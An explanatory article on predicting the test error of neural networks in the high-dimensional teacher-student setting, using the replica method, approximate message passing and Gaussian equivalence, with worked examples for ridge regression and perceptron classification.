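# Predicting the test error of neural networks with the replica method, message passing and Gaussian equivalence

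## What is the test error being predicted, and in what setting?

The test error of a neural network, or generalisation error, is its average error on fresh inputs from the same source as its training data. For a network trained on photographs, this can't be calculated in advance because nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs, so practitioners measure it on held-out examples. Since the late 1980s, statistical physicists have instead chosen artificial data sources simple enough to write down in a line, and calculated the test error of a network trained on n examples from them. The answers are exact only in a limit, usually the proportional limit, where the number of samples n, the input dimension d and the width of the network (its number of hidden neurons, if it has any) go to infinity at fixed ratios. However, the formulas are already accurate at moderate sizes. In *Generalization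 error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020) compared their formulas with ordinary scikit-learn fits at d = 1,000 and found such a close match that they left the error bars off the plots.

### Teacher and student

In this set-up, a teacher network with random weights labels the inputs. A student network is then trained on those inputs and labels, without access to the teacher's weights.

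Each input x has d independent standard Gaussian entries. The simplest teacher has one layer. Its weight vector w*, which also has d entries, turns x into a single number, the pre-activation ν = w*·x/√d, and the label is y = f(ν). Dividing by √d keeps ν of order one as d grows. If f is the sign function, the teacher is a perceptron and the labels are +1 or −1. If f is the identity and Gaussian noise z of variance σ² is added, then y = ν + z and the task is linear regression. In both cases, the sample ratio α = n/d measures the amount of data.

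A two-layer teacher has k hidden neurons, each with its own weight vector w_j, and computes

F(x) = (1/√k) Σ_j v_j σ(w_j·x/√d),

where σ(·), with an argument, is a nonlinear activation function such as tanh, and the v_j are output weights. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, grant that a network may look like an artificial source of data. Their defence is that networks can approximate very general functions, so learning a network teaches something about learning functions at large. That is a fair point about the labels. It does nothing for the inputs, and Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues (2020), in *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model*, single out independent Gaussian inputs as an important limitation of the older work, because real inputs tend to lie near a surface of much lower dimension.

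### Minimising a loss, or averaging over the posterior

Most of the literature studies one of two students. The first uses empirical risk minimisation, as practitioners do. It chooses the weights ŵ that minimise a loss summed over the n samples, plus a penalty such as (λ/2)‖w‖². The test error need not use the same function as the training loss. For example, one can train with the logistic loss and then count misclassified inputs. *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks* (Cui, 2024) therefore defines the test error with a separate metric.

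The Bayesian student is also given the teacher's architecture, the distribution of the teacher's weights and the noise level, but not the weights themselves. It uses Bayes' rule to compute the posterior, which is the probability distribution over candidate weight vectors given the data, and averages over the posterior to make predictions. No method can do better on average, so its error is the Bayes-optimal error. Nobody has this information outside synthetic problems, so the Bayesian student's error serves mainly as a lower bound for comparing the other students.

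One calculation can cover both students because both correspond to Gibbs distributions. A Gibbs distribution gives each candidate w a probability proportional to exp(−β × training loss), where 1/β is called the temperature. As β goes to infinity, the distribution concentrates on the loss minimiser. At β = 1, with the loss equal to minus the log-probability of the teacher's weights and labels, it is the posterior. *Four lectures on Statistical Physics of Learning* (Loureiro, 2024) sets the problem up this way.

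### Why three numbers suffice

Take a single-layer teacher and a trained single-layer student ŵ, and feed both a fresh input x. The teacher's pre-activation is ν = w*·x/√d and the student's is ω = ŵ·x/√d. Both are linear in the same Gaussian vector, and x had no influence on ŵ, so once the weights are given (ν, ω) is exactly a Gaussian pair with mean zero. Its covariance has three entries, the overlaps:

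- ρ = ‖w*‖²/d, teacher with teacher,
- m = ŵ·w*/d, teacher with student,
- q = ‖ŵ‖²/d, student with student.

Any error that compares the two outputs on a fresh input is an average over this pair, so it depends on the student's d weights only through m and q. This argument fails on the training inputs because ŵ depends on them, so the training error needs a separate calculation.

We still need the values of m and q. For a finite training set, they vary with the draw of the data. In the proportional limit this variation vanishes, and Aubin and colleagues proved, for convex losses with a squared penalty, that m and q converge to the solution of a few equations in scalar unknowns. Deriving those equations is the hard part, and the replica method and message passing are two ways to do it.

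For the Bayesian student, the overlaps m and q are equal, so only one of them is needed. The student's weight estimate is the posterior mean ŵ = E[w* | data], so the average of ŵ·w* equals the average of ŵ·E[w* | data], which is the average of ‖ŵ‖². The equality m = q is a case of what physicists call the Nishimori identity. It generally fails for a loss minimiser and for a Bayesian with the wrong prior.

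### Squared error

For regression with y = ν + z, the noise on a fresh label is independent of everything else, so

E(y − ω)² = E(ν − ω)² + σ² = ρ − 2m + q + σ².

Papers differ on whether the test error includes the noise variance σ². Loureiro's formula for the limiting error of ridge regression on noisy labels, ρ + q − 2m, excludes it and so gives the excess error.

Suppose ρ = 1, σ² = 0.5 and n = 3d, and the student is fit by ordinary least squares. Its weights are then the teacher's plus an error that comes entirely from the noise and has no systematic alignment with w*, so m = ρ = 1. For α > 1, q exceeds 1 by the excess error σ²/(α − 1), which is 0.25 here. The test error is 1 − 2 + 1.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, of which 0.5 is noise that no student could remove. A student with all weights zero has m = q = 0 and error 1.5. Least squares has the same error at α = 1.5 and a larger one between α =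 1 and α = 1.5, diverging at α = 1.

Without noise, the excess is zero for every α above 1, since n linear equations determine d unknowns once n reaches d. Krogh and Hertz found this transition to perfect generalisation at α = 1 in an early study of a linear student trained on the outputs of a teacher perceptron.

### Sign error

For classification the question is how often ν and ω have opposite signs. Rescaling either one does not change its sign, so only their correlation c = m/√(ρq) can matter. Now draw two unit vectors in the plane at an angle θ = arccos(c), and a random Gaussian point g. The projections of g on the two vectors have the same joint distribution as the rescaled ν and ω. They disagree in sign when g falls in one of two opposite wedges, each of angle θ, out of a full turn of 2π. So

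test error = 2θ/2π = (1/π) arccos( m/√(ρq) ).

For example, suppose that ρ = 1 and α = 3 still, the teacher outputs sign(ν), and the student fits these ±1 labels by least squares. The best linear approximation to sign(ν) is √(2/π)·ν, and the remainder has variance 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.363 and behaves here like label noise. This gives m = √(2/π) ≈ 0.798 and q ≈ 0.637 + 0.363/2 ≈ 0.818. The correlation is 0.882, so the student misclassifies 15.6% of fresh inputs. Multiplying the student's weights by ten would not change this error rate but would greatly increase the squared error.

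The same arithmetic reproduces several results from Aubin and colleagues. As α falls towards 1, the error rises to one half, the peak on their curve for the unpenalised student. For large α, the error falls as 0.2405/√α, the rate they derived for the square loss at any penalty. They also found, at first numerically, that the best penalty is λ ≈ 0.5708 for every α, which is the ratio of the two variances above, 0.363/0.637, or π/2 − 1.

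Other students do much better than least squares on this task. At large α, Aubin and colleagues give an error of 0.4417/α for the Bayes-optimal classifier and 0.500/α for the maximum-margin classifier, which picks the separating boundary furthest from the nearest training points. At α = 100 these are roughly 0.44% and 0.50%, against 2.4% for least squares. Surprisingly, logistic regression with a tuned penalty came within about 10⁻⁵ of the Bayes-optimal error without using the prior. They add that logistic regression does very poorly when the teacher's rule is not linearly separable.

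Averaging over the posterior also increases the correlation with the teacher. A single weight vector drawn from the posterior has the same overlap m with the teacher as the posterior mean, but it has the same length as the teacher, so its correlation with the teacher is m/ρ instead of √(m/ρ). With ρ = 1 and m = 0.8, the single draw errs on 20.5% of inputs and the average on 14.8%. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026) gives the general formula and notes that the Bayesian error is always smaller.

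Label noise increases ρ in the sign formula. If the teacher adds noise of variance σ² before taking the sign, then with unit-length weights the error against the noisy labels is arccos(m/√(1 + σ²))/π, the form given in *Non-equilibrium physics* (2023). At σ² = 0.1, even a student with exactly the teacher's weights gets 9.7% of the noisy labels wrong.

The same approach applies to networks with several outputs or several hidden neurons, but it needs more overlaps. In *Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron* (2022), the numbers ρ, m and q become small matrices, and the error is the probability that two correlated Gaussian vectors give different classes. *Generalization properties of the token perceptron* (2026) treats labels that are directions in space. When the space has one dimension, its error reduces to arccos(r)/π, where r is the correlation. A two-layer student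 with k neurons learning from a k-neuron teacher has k × k overlap matrices. The approach still works while k stays fixed, but when k grows with d, so does the number of overlaps, and it is no longer obvious that a few numbers determine the error.

### Typical case and worst case

Statistical learning theory usually bounds the test error instead of calculating it. Uniform convergence, the standard argument, controls the gap between training and test error for all weight vectors at once, and for the perceptron this gap is of order √(d/n), that is α^(−1/2). The labels here are always separable, so training error can reach zero, and the bound on the gap then becomes a bound on the test error. The maximum-margin error falls faster, as 1/α. Aubin and colleagues point out that an earlier replica calculation found weight vectors that do have errors of order α^(−1/2), and a guarantee for all weights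 has to cover them even if training never picks them. A bound based on the margin is even looser. It is about 4√(q/α), and q grows like α² for the maximum-margin solution, so the bound increases with more data.

A typical-case prediction of the test error holds for only one distribution of inputs and one kind of teacher. Gerace and colleagues think it is unclear whether typical-case calculations or general bounds will lead to a complete theory, and they recommend pursuing both. Even if real data do not look Gaussian, the exact calculations can at least show how loose a general bound is in a problem where the test error is known.

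### Where the calculation came from

Cui traces the physics approach to Elizabeth Gardner's work on perceptrons. A central question then was storage, which *Lecture notes perceptrons v1.0* describes as whether a network can fit labels chosen by coin flips. If a teacher generates the labels instead, the network has a rule to learn. Krzakala's 2019 slides list Carnevali and Patarnello (1987) and Tishby, Levin and Solla (1989) among the early teacher-student papers, and Loureiro credits Gardner and Derrida (1989) with the first replica calculation for single-layer teachers. *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* (1989) also studied learning from a teacher, in its case a reference perceptron with noisy examples.

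An early and surprising result was that a student perceptron with weights restricted to ±1 jumps to zero error at a finite α. *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* credits this finding to Gardner and Derrida, Györgyi, and Sompolinsky and co-workers, and proves that at α = 2.0821 the teacher is, with probability approaching one, the only such perceptron consistent with the data. In *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung contrasted this with smoothly varying weights, where the error falls only as the inverse of the number of examples. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, extended the theory to rules the student cannot represent.

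### Four regimes

During the 1990s the field moved on to networks with a few hidden neurons and stayed with them for a long time. Barbier and colleagues describe the cases that theorists have solved since, including very wide networks with effectively frozen inner weights and deep networks with linear activations. The four regimes that matter most for what follows differ in which weights training can change and in the number of samples per trainable weight.

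| Regime | Sizes | What training changes | Samples per trained weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few hidden neurons | k fixed, n proportional to d | First layer (kd weights), often with a fixed output layer | Constant |
| Random first layer | n, p and d proportional | Output layer only (p weights) | Constant |
| Wide network, n proportional to d | k proportional to d | All layers (about kd weights) | Shrinks like 1/d |
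| Wide network, n proportional to d² | k proportional to d | All layers (about kd weights) | Constant |

Here p is the number of fixed random features and k is the number of trained neurons. With a random first layer, the student's output is a weighted sum of nonlinear functions of x, so the Gaussian-pair argument no longer applies directly. Gerace and colleagues use Gaussian equivalence, which replaces each nonlinear feature with a linear one plus noise, to recover a Gaussian pair with an adjusted covariance.

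The two wide regimes are easy to confuse but behave very differently. Barbier and colleagues ran experiments with d = 150 and k = 75, a network with 11,325 weights. At α = n/d = 3, it would be trained on 450 samples, far too few to determine its weights. The last regime uses the ratio α₂ = n/d² instead, and at α₂ = 0.5 the same network has 11,250 samples, about one per weight.

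## How does the replica method compute the test error?

For a single-layer student, the data affect the test error only through the overlaps m and q. The replica method calculates these overlaps when n and d are large. The method comes from the physics of spin glasses, which are magnetic materials whose atoms interact with random strengths. Loureiro credits Edwards and Anderson with introducing it to that field in 1975.

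The inputs and the teacher are as before, and from here on Δ stands for the variance of any label noise. The student minimises

L(w) = Σ_i ℓ(y_i, w·x_i/√d) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

### An average logarithm

The calculation starts by replacing the minimiser of L with random samples from the Gibbs distribution, whose density is exp(−βL(w))/Z with normalising constant Z = ∫ exp(−βL(w)) dw. log Z is useful because −(log Z)/β approaches the smallest value of L for large β, and the derivative of log Z with respect to λ gives the average squared length of the student's weights.

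For large d, log Z/d is nearly the same for every training set, but Z is the exponential of something of size d, so a few rare training sets can dominate its average. For example, if log Z were Gaussian with mean 5d and variance 2d, the average of Z would be exp(6d), although log Z would be close to 5d for almost every training set. We therefore need the average of log Z. Divided by n, this average is the free entropy. The formulas below divide by d instead, which only multiplies the result by α.

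The logarithm makes it hard to average over the data, since it stops the average from splitting into one factor per sample. The replica method gets around this with the identity

E log Z = lim (1/s) log E[Zˢ] as s → 0.

The identity is exact. In the example above, E[Zˢ] = exp(d(5s + s²)), so (1/sd) log E[Zˢ] = 5 + s. This equals 6, 7 and 8 for s = 1, 2 and 3, and extending the line back to s = 0 gives the right answer, 5. The replica method extrapolates in the same way for the real Z, whose moments we can calculate only for whole-number s.

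### Averaging over the data

When s is a whole number, Zˢ is an integral over s weight vectors w¹, …, wˢ, called copies or replicas, all facing the same training set. The samples are independent, so the average over the data is the n-th power of an average over one sample:

E[Zˢ] = ∫ dw¹…dwˢ exp(−(βλ/2) Σ_a ‖wᵃ‖²) · ( E exp[−β Σ_a ℓ(y, ω_a)] )ⁿ.

Here ω_a = wᵃ·x/√d is the pre-activation of copy a. Given the weights, ν and the ω_a are again jointly Gaussian, and their covariances are the overlaps ρ, m_a = w*·wᵃ/d and Q_ab = wᵃ·wᵇ/d. The high-dimensional average over x therefore becomes an average over s + 1 numbers. But the result depends on the overlaps Q_ab, so the copies are no longer independent, which is expected because copies that fit the same data tend to resemble each other.

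The integrand now depends on the weights only through the overlaps. We can therefore integrate over the overlaps instead and weight each choice by the volume of weight space that has those overlaps. Up to constants, this volume is the determinant of Q − mmᵀ/ρ raised to the power d/2, since that determinant is the squared volume of the box spanned by the parts of the copies perpendicular to w*. This gives

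E[Zˢ] ≈ ∫ dm dQ exp(d·Φ_s), with

Φ_s = ½ log det(Q − mmᵀ/ρ) − (βλ/2) Σ_a Q_aa + α log E exp[−β Σ_a ℓ(y, ω_a)].

The determinant is largest when the copies spread out over many directions, and the last term is largest when they all fit the labels. The sample ratio α sets the relative weight of the two terms.

### Replica symmetry, zero copies and zero temperature

The number of overlaps does not grow with d, while the exponent is proportional to d, so the largest value of Φ_s dominates the integral as d → ∞. This saddle-point step is standard for a whole number of copies. However, we need the answer for s near zero, and a matrix can't have a fractional number of rows, so we have to guess a form for the solution whose dependence on s is explicit.

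The simplest guess, replica symmetry, sets m_a = m for every copy, Q_ab = q for every pair of different copies, and Q_aa = q + v. Physically, this assumes that any two weight vectors drawn from the Gibbs distribution for the same training set have the same overlap q, up to fluctuations that vanish as d grows.

Under this assumption, we can write ω_a = ω + √v·ξ_a. The Gaussian ω is common to all copies, with variance q and covariance m with ν, and each ξ_a is an independent standard Gaussian. The average over the ξ_a then splits into s identical factors. The determinant is also explicit, equal to vˢ⁻¹(v + s(q − m²/ρ)). Dividing Φ_s by s and letting s → 0 gives

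E log Z/d = ½ log v + (q − m²/ρ)/(2v) − (βλ/2)(q + v) + α E log E_ξ exp[−βℓ(y, ω + √v·ξ)],

evaluated at the m, q and v where its derivatives vanish, with constants dropped. Here E_ξ averages over ξ alone. The word "extremum" replaces "maximum" for a strange reason. There are s(s−1)/2 pairs of copies, and this number is negative when s lies between 0 and 1, so a maximum over q can turn into a minimum. This step also takes d → ∞ before s → 0, whereas the original question has the limits in the other order.

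Finally, β goes to infinity. If there is one minimiser, the samples shrink onto it and their variance falls like 1/β, so we set v = V/β and keep V fixed. The average over ξ then picks out its largest term, and the minimum loss per dimension becomes

min L/d = extremum over m, q, V of { λq/2 + α E min_z [ℓ(y, z) + (z − ω)²/(2V)] − (q − m²/ρ)/(2V) }.

In the inner minimum, ω behaves like the student's pre-activation on an input left out of the training set, and z is the pre-activation after the student has trained on that input too. When V is large, training on a single example can change the student's prediction for that example a lot.

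In *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021) did the calculation for inputs with any covariance. They kept three extra variables, V̂, q̂ and m̂, which enforce the definitions of the overlaps. Eliminating these for uncorrelated inputs gives the formula above. Cui follows the same steps for networks with a few hidden neurons, where m, q and V become small matrices.

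### Ridge regression in full

Take y = ν + noise and ℓ = ½(y − ω)². The inner minimum is (y − ω)²/(2(1 + V)). Its average involves E(y − ω)², which is just the test error with label noise included:

E = ρ + Δ − 2m + q.

So the quantity to extremise is ½[λq + αE/(1+V) − (q − m²/ρ)/V]. The derivatives with respect to q, m and V give, in that order,

1/V = λ + α/(1+V),

m/(ρV) = α/(1+V),

(q − m²/ρ)/V² = αE/(1+V)².

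Papers usually write these as a loop. With V̂ = m̂ = α/(1+V) and q̂ = αE/(1+V)², they become

V = 1/(λ+V̂), m = ρm̂/(λ+V̂), q = (ρm̂² + q̂)/(λ+V̂)².

Most losses require a computer to iterate the loop until the numbers stop changing. For ridge regression we can solve it by hand, since the equation for V involves no other unknown. Multiplying it out gives λV² + (α + λ − 1)V − 1 = 0, which has one positive root. Then m = ρ(1 − λV), and putting q into the definition of E gives

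E = (Δ + ρλ²V²) / (1 − m²/(αρ²)).

Now let λ → 0. For α > 1 the root tends to V = 1/(α−1), so λV → 0 and m = ρ. The formula reduces to E = Δα/(α−1), and subtracting the noise Δ leaves

excess error = Δ/(α−1).

For α < 1, V grows like (1−α)/λ, so λV → 1 − α and m = ρα. Then E = ρ(1−α) + Δ/(1−α), and

excess error = ρ(1−α) + Δα/(1−α).

The table shows the values of these formulas at ρ = 1 and Δ = 0.1. Its last column uses a penalty of λ = 0.1 instead of λ → 0.

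| α | m | q | Excess from missing signal | Excess from fitted noise | Excess error, λ → 0 | Excess error, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

A student with all weights zero ignores its input and has an excess error of ρ = 1. The unpenalised student does no better than this at α = 0.9 and α = 1.1, and does worse between them. Its error is higher at α = 0.9 than at α = 0.5, even though it has more data.

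The peak at α = 1 comes entirely from label noise. With fewer samples than dimensions, the n inputs span only n of the d directions, and the student learns only the part of the teacher's weights within that span. This accounts for the term ρ(1−α), which falls steadily to zero at α = 1. But the student also fits all n labels exactly, including their noise. When n is close to d, some combinations of the weights barely affect the outputs on the training inputs, and the student has to change those combinations a lot to reproduce the noise, which increases its error on fresh inputs.

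When α > 1, the noise adds Δ/μ to the squared weight error along an eigenvector of XᵀX/d with eigenvalue μ, where X is the n × d matrix of inputs. The smallest eigenvalue is close to (√α − 1)², which is 0.17 at α = 2 but only 0.0024 at α = 1.1. The average of Δ/μ over all the eigenvalues is Δ/(α−1), which is small when α is far above 1 because there is enough data to average out the noise.

The problem is not visible in the training error. Loureiro and colleagues point out that for ridge regression the training error equals E/(1+V)². This is because training on an example shrinks the student's residual on it by the factor 1 + V. In the limit λ → 0, the training error is zero below α = 1 and Δ(α−1)/α above. At α = 1.1 it is 0.009, while the test error on noisy labels is 1.1.

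A penalty removes the peak in the error. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) gives the best penalty, which in the notation used here is λ = Δ/ρ for every α. The table's last column uses this penalty with ρ = 1 and Δ = 0.1, and the error there falls steadily as α grows. At α = 1 the error is 0.27 with this penalty and infinite without one.

The same rule explains the best penalty of about 0.5708 that Aubin and colleagues found for squared loss on sign labels, where the nonlinear part of the label acts as the noise.

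Ridge regression is also a good test of the replica method, because the student's weights have a closed formula in terms of X. Random matrix theory can average that formula over the data without copies, and Loureiro notes that the two methods give the same answer.

### When to trust replica symmetry

For a convex loss with a squared penalty, L has a single minimum and curvature at least λ in every direction. The Gibbs distribution therefore has variance at most 1/(βλ) in any direction. Two samples from it lie close to the same centre, and their overlap fluctuates only by order 1/√d. So replica symmetry holds, and Loureiro and colleagues proved the resulting formula for convex losses without using replicas.

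The other safe case is the Bayes-optimal student, even when its posterior is far from convex. The argument relies on the Nishimori identity. Imagine generating a problem by drawing the teacher w* from its distribution and then drawing the data. We get the same joint distribution by drawing the data first and then drawing w* from the posterior given those data. So, for someone who sees only the data, the teacher is one more posterior sample, and swapping it with a sample w¹ changes no average:

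E f(data, w¹, w²) = E f(data, w¹, w*) for any function f.

Setting f = w¹·w²/d gives q = m, and setting f = ‖w¹‖²/d gives q + v = ρ, so only m remains unknown.

The ridge formulas confirm this. If the teacher's weights and the noise are Gaussian, ridge regression with λ = Δ/ρ computes the posterior mean. At α = 2, the formulas give m = q = 0.916 with this penalty, and m = 1 and q = 1.1 without it.

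The identity implies that the overlap between two samples has the same distribution as the overlap between a sample and the teacher, but not that this distribution is concentrated at one value. For example, if the labels depend only on |ν|, then w and −w fit the data equally well, and overlaps come in pairs ±q. The proofs of replica symmetry for Bayes-optimal students need extra steps to handle such cases.

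Replica symmetry can also hold when the equations have several solutions. In that case one has to compare their free entropies to find the right one, because iterating the equations leads to whichever solution is nearest the starting point.

### Replica symmetry breaking

A non-convex loss can have many minima that are nearly equally good and far apart. Two samples from the Gibbs distribution may then land near the same minimum or near different ones, so their overlap no longer has a single typical value. This is called replica symmetry breaking. The simplest description divides the copies into groups, with one overlap inside a group and a smaller one between groups. Giorgio Parisi repeated the division within each group infinitely many times, which replaces the single number q with a function.

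The standard example is the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model of a spin glass, where the task is to choose d signs to maximise a random quadratic form. The replica-symmetric calculation gives a maximum of √(2/π) ≈ 0.798 per sign. This is about 5% too high, since Parisi's formula gives 0.7632 (Montanari, 2026, *Spin Glass Concepts in Computer Science, Statistics, and Learning*). Michel Talagrand proved the finite-temperature version of Parisi's formula, and Auffinger and Chen later extended it to zero temperature.

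Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues (2025) proved in *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions* that the replica-symmetric formula remains correct for non-convex single-layer problems, under regularity conditions, as long as a stability condition holds. This condition, which physicists call the replicon or de Almeida–Thouless condition, is that a small difference between copies would die out rather than grow.

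For ridge regression, the condition is αV²/(1+V)² < 1. The left-hand side equals m²/(αρ²), the quantity subtracted from 1 in the denominator of E. It stays below 1 for any λ > 0. As λ → 0, it tends to α when α < 1 and to 1/α when α > 1, so its limit is 1 only at the peak, α = 1.

Vilucchio and colleagues apply their theorem to the Tukey loss, a non-convex loss that limits the influence of outliers, and show that it beats the more common convex Huber loss on contaminated data. They also apply the theorem to negative penalties, which reward large weights. Their proof uses the replica-symmetric value as a lower bound on the minimum training loss. When the stability test fails, that value is therefore likely to be below the true minimum, just as the prediction for the spin glass was above the true maximum.

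The amount of data can affect whether replica symmetry breaks. Montanari and Zhou (2026), in *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization*, describe a student that maximises the correlation between its output and the labels over weight vectors of fixed length. Earlier results suggest that, above a threshold in α, the global optimum is unique, overlaps positively with the teacher and can be found by efficient algorithms. Below the threshold there may be many separated near-optima, and either these are roughly orthogonal to the teacher or a better optimum exists that is hard to find or lies in a poorly curved region. The threshold depends on the noise, on how the labels depend on ν and on the student's activation function, and it can be zero or infinite.

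Below the threshold, Montanari and Zhou use the replica method to derive a Parisi-type formula for the best achievable objective, with an extremum over a non-decreasing function on the interval from 0 to 1. Setting that function to zero recovers the replica-symmetric formula above, with a loss in place of their objective and the weights held at fixed length. Even if the formula is right, it describes the best weights that exist, and a training algorithm may stop at worse ones.

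### Why the method is not a proof

Replica symmetry is an assumption that one can often check afterwards, but Loureiro names two steps in the treatment of s that nobody knows how to justify in general. One is swapping the limits d → ∞ and s → 0. The other is calculating E[Zˢ] for whole numbers s and then treating the result as valid for all s.

Extrapolating from whole numbers to s = 0 can give the wrong slope, as the earlier example shows. There, log E[Zˢ]/d was 5s + s², which has slope 5 at s = 0. The function 5s + s² + 0.1 sin(πs) takes the same values at every whole number and is also convex, as the true function must be, but its slope at zero is 5 + 0.1π ≈ 5.31. The formula without the sine is the natural choice, but the whole-number moments alone don't determine it. Similarly, the right guess for the overlap matrix at s = 2 or s = 3 may be wrong near s = 0, so a calculation that looks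 correct for whole numbers can miss replica symmetry breaking.

The replica method remains in use because it is so general. Loureiro remarks that none of the rigorous techniques handles both Bayesian students and loss minimisers, with nearly arbitrary losses and priors, in a single calculation. Physicists therefore often find a formula with replicas first, and mathematicians prove it later by other means, one class of problems at a time. Montanari and Zhou call the replica method non-rigorous and state their own Parisi-type formula as a conjecture.

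## How does message passing compute the test error, and why do its equations match?

The replica method predicts the overlaps of a trained student without computing its weights, whereas message passing computes the weights step by step from one training set. When n and d are large, a recursion in a few scalars predicts the test error after each step, and this recursion is the replica equations with a step number added.

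### From belief propagation to a usable algorithm

Belief propagation is an iterative algorithm that estimates the distribution of each variable in a large interacting system. Montanari traces it to Gallager's work on decoding in the 1960s and notes that it was rediscovered in the 1980s for inference on graphs. Physicists had meanwhile developed the closely related cavity method, which compares a spin glass with the same spin glass minus one spin.

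Here the variables are the d weights, and they interact through the n samples. For each weight j and sample i, the algorithm keeps two messages. One is the distribution of w_j based on every sample except i. The other describes how well each value of w_j explains the label y_i, averaged over the other weights according to their current messages. The first message excludes sample i so that the algorithm doesn't count that sample's information twice.

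Belief propagation is exact when the graph of interactions is a tree. Here every sample involves every weight, so the graph is full of loops. The method still works for large d because each weight j affects the pre-activation of each sample i only weakly, through the small coefficient x_ij/√d.

The weak links also simplify the messages. Without weight j, the pre-activation of sample i is a sum of d − 1 small, nearly independent terms, so it is close to Gaussian, and its distribution depends on the messages only through their means and variances. Adding weight j back shifts it by about 1/√d, so a second-order expansion is enough and all the messages become Gaussian. Cui works through this relaxed version, which is still unwieldy because every weight–sample pair has several numbers to update, and there are two million pairs when n = 2,000 and d = 1,000.

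To remove the pairs, we replace the estimate of w_j without sample i by a single overall estimate ŵ_j. The two differ only by about 1/√d, but the pre-activation of sample i adds up d of these differences, each correlated with x_ij, so their sum does not vanish as d grows. Keeping the differences to first order gives a correction term and a closed set of equations with about n + d unknowns. The result is generalised approximate message passing (GAMP).

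### The algorithm line by line

Start with ŵ = 0, f = 0 and V = 1. Each step has four lines.

1. Estimate the outputs: ω_i = x_i·ŵ/√d − V f_i, with f_i from the previous step.
2. Apply the output function: f_i = (z_i − ω_i)/V, where z_i minimises ℓ(y_i, z) + (z − ω_i)²/(2V).
3. Estimate the weights: b_j = Σ_i x_ij f_i/√d + A ŵ_j, where A = −(1/d) Σ_i ∂f_i/∂ω_i.
4. Apply the denoiser: ŵ_j = b_j/(λ + A), and set V = 1/(λ + A).

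The minimisation in line 2 is the inner minimum from the replica formula. It moves the prediction for sample i towards its label, and f_i measures how far. Line 3 passes these moves back to the weights, and the denoiser in line 4 turns the noisy number b_j into an estimate of w_j. Cui's version has a separate V for each sample and a separate A for each weight, but with independent standard inputs the V values are nearly equal to each other, as are the A values, so a single V and a single A are enough. Most of the computation in a step is two multiplications by the data matrix X.

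Researchers in several fields derived versions of this iteration. Thouless, Anderson and Palmer wrote down the corrected equations for a spin glass in 1977, and Kabashima derived a similar algorithm from belief propagation in 2003 to separate the signals of many users on one radio channel. Donoho, Maleki and Montanari introduced approximate message passing (AMP) under that name in 2009 to recover sparse signals from few measurements. Rangan extended it to general output functions, and Bayati and Montanari proved that a recursion tracks its error for Gaussian matrices.

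### The Onsager correction

The terms −V f_i in line 1 and +A ŵ_j in line 3 are called Onsager corrections, after the physicist Lars Onsager. Without them, the algorithm would reuse the same data as if they were new.

The correction in line 1 removes the part of sample i's prediction that comes from its own label. In one step, sample i adds x_ij f_i/√d to b_j, and the denoiser multiplies this by V. When the next step computes x_i·ŵ/√d, the result therefore includes (1/d) Σ_j x_ij² V f_i, which is close to V f_i. Line 1 subtracts this term. The correction in line 3 has the same origin. Each f_i depends on ŵ_j through ω_i, and summed over the samples this dependence contributes −A ŵ_j to b_j.

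Without the first correction, message passing for ridge regression diverges at α = 2 and λ = 0.1. V settles at 0.844, and each uncorrected step then multiplies the error in the weights by about −1.75 along the direction in which the training inputs vary most. Smaller steps would make the iteration converge, but to the wrong weights, because any fixed point of the uncorrected iteration is the ridge solution for a penalty of λ(1 + V) = 0.18 instead of 0.1.

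Gradient descent has the same problem of reused data, and *Decoupled Descent* (Lovig, 2026) gives a simple example. All the labels are zero, and the student takes one gradient step from weights chosen independently of the data. With α = 1 and a step size of 0.25, the training error falls to 0.31 of its starting value, while the test error falls only to 0.625 of its starting value.

Lovig adds Onsager-type corrections to gradient descent and proves that, for inputs from a mixture of finitely many Gaussians, the training error then matches the test error in the proportional limit. In the example, the corrected step raises both errors to 1.06 times the starting value, because the correction also removes the part of the gradient that shrinks the weights towards zero. Lovig's general algorithm can add shrinkage back with a separate factor, much as the denoiser does in GAMP.

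In practice, the training error can then guide early stopping and hyperparameter choice without held-out validation data. On image features from CIFAR-10, which are not a Gaussian mixture, the match is only approximate, but the gap is smaller than with ordinary gradient descent.

### State evolution

Once the corrections are in place, the algorithm's variables have a simple distribution. After any fixed number of steps, as n and d grow,

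b_j ≈ m̂ w*_j + √q̂ · g_j,

where g_j is a standard Gaussian, and m̂ and q̂ are the same for all weights. So each b_j looks like the true weight, rescaled, plus Gaussian noise of known size. Similarly, the teacher's pre-activation ν_i and the estimate ω_i behave like a Gaussian pair with covariances ρ, m and q. This is how the teacher's and student's outputs behave on a fresh input, although sample i belongs to the training set.

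These statements describe averages over many weights or samples, such as the mean squared error, not single coordinates. State evolution is the recursion that gives m, q, m̂ and q̂ at each step.

For ridge regression, the derivation takes a few lines. The output function f_i = (y_i − ω_i)/(1 + V) has slope −1/(1 + V) in ω_i, so A = α/(1 + V). The label y_i contains the term x_ij w*_j/√d. When line 3 multiplies f_i by x_ij/√d and sums over the samples, this term contributes α/(1 + V) times w*_j, so m̂ = α/(1 + V). The rest of the sum has n nearly independent terms, each with variance 𝔼[f_i²]/d. Since 𝔼[(y − ω)²] is the test error E, including label noise, their total variance is q̂ = αE/(1 + V)².

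The denoiser divides b_j by λ + A. Averaging ŵ_j w*_j and ŵ_j² over the weights then gives the new m and q. Written with V̂ for A, the result is

| Replica variable | Its meaning in the algorithm | Value for ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| V̂ | A, the sensitivity of the outputs f | α/(1 + V) |
| m̂ | Strength of the teacher's weight in b_j | α/(1 + V) |
| q̂ | Variance of the noise in b_j | αE/(1 + V)² |
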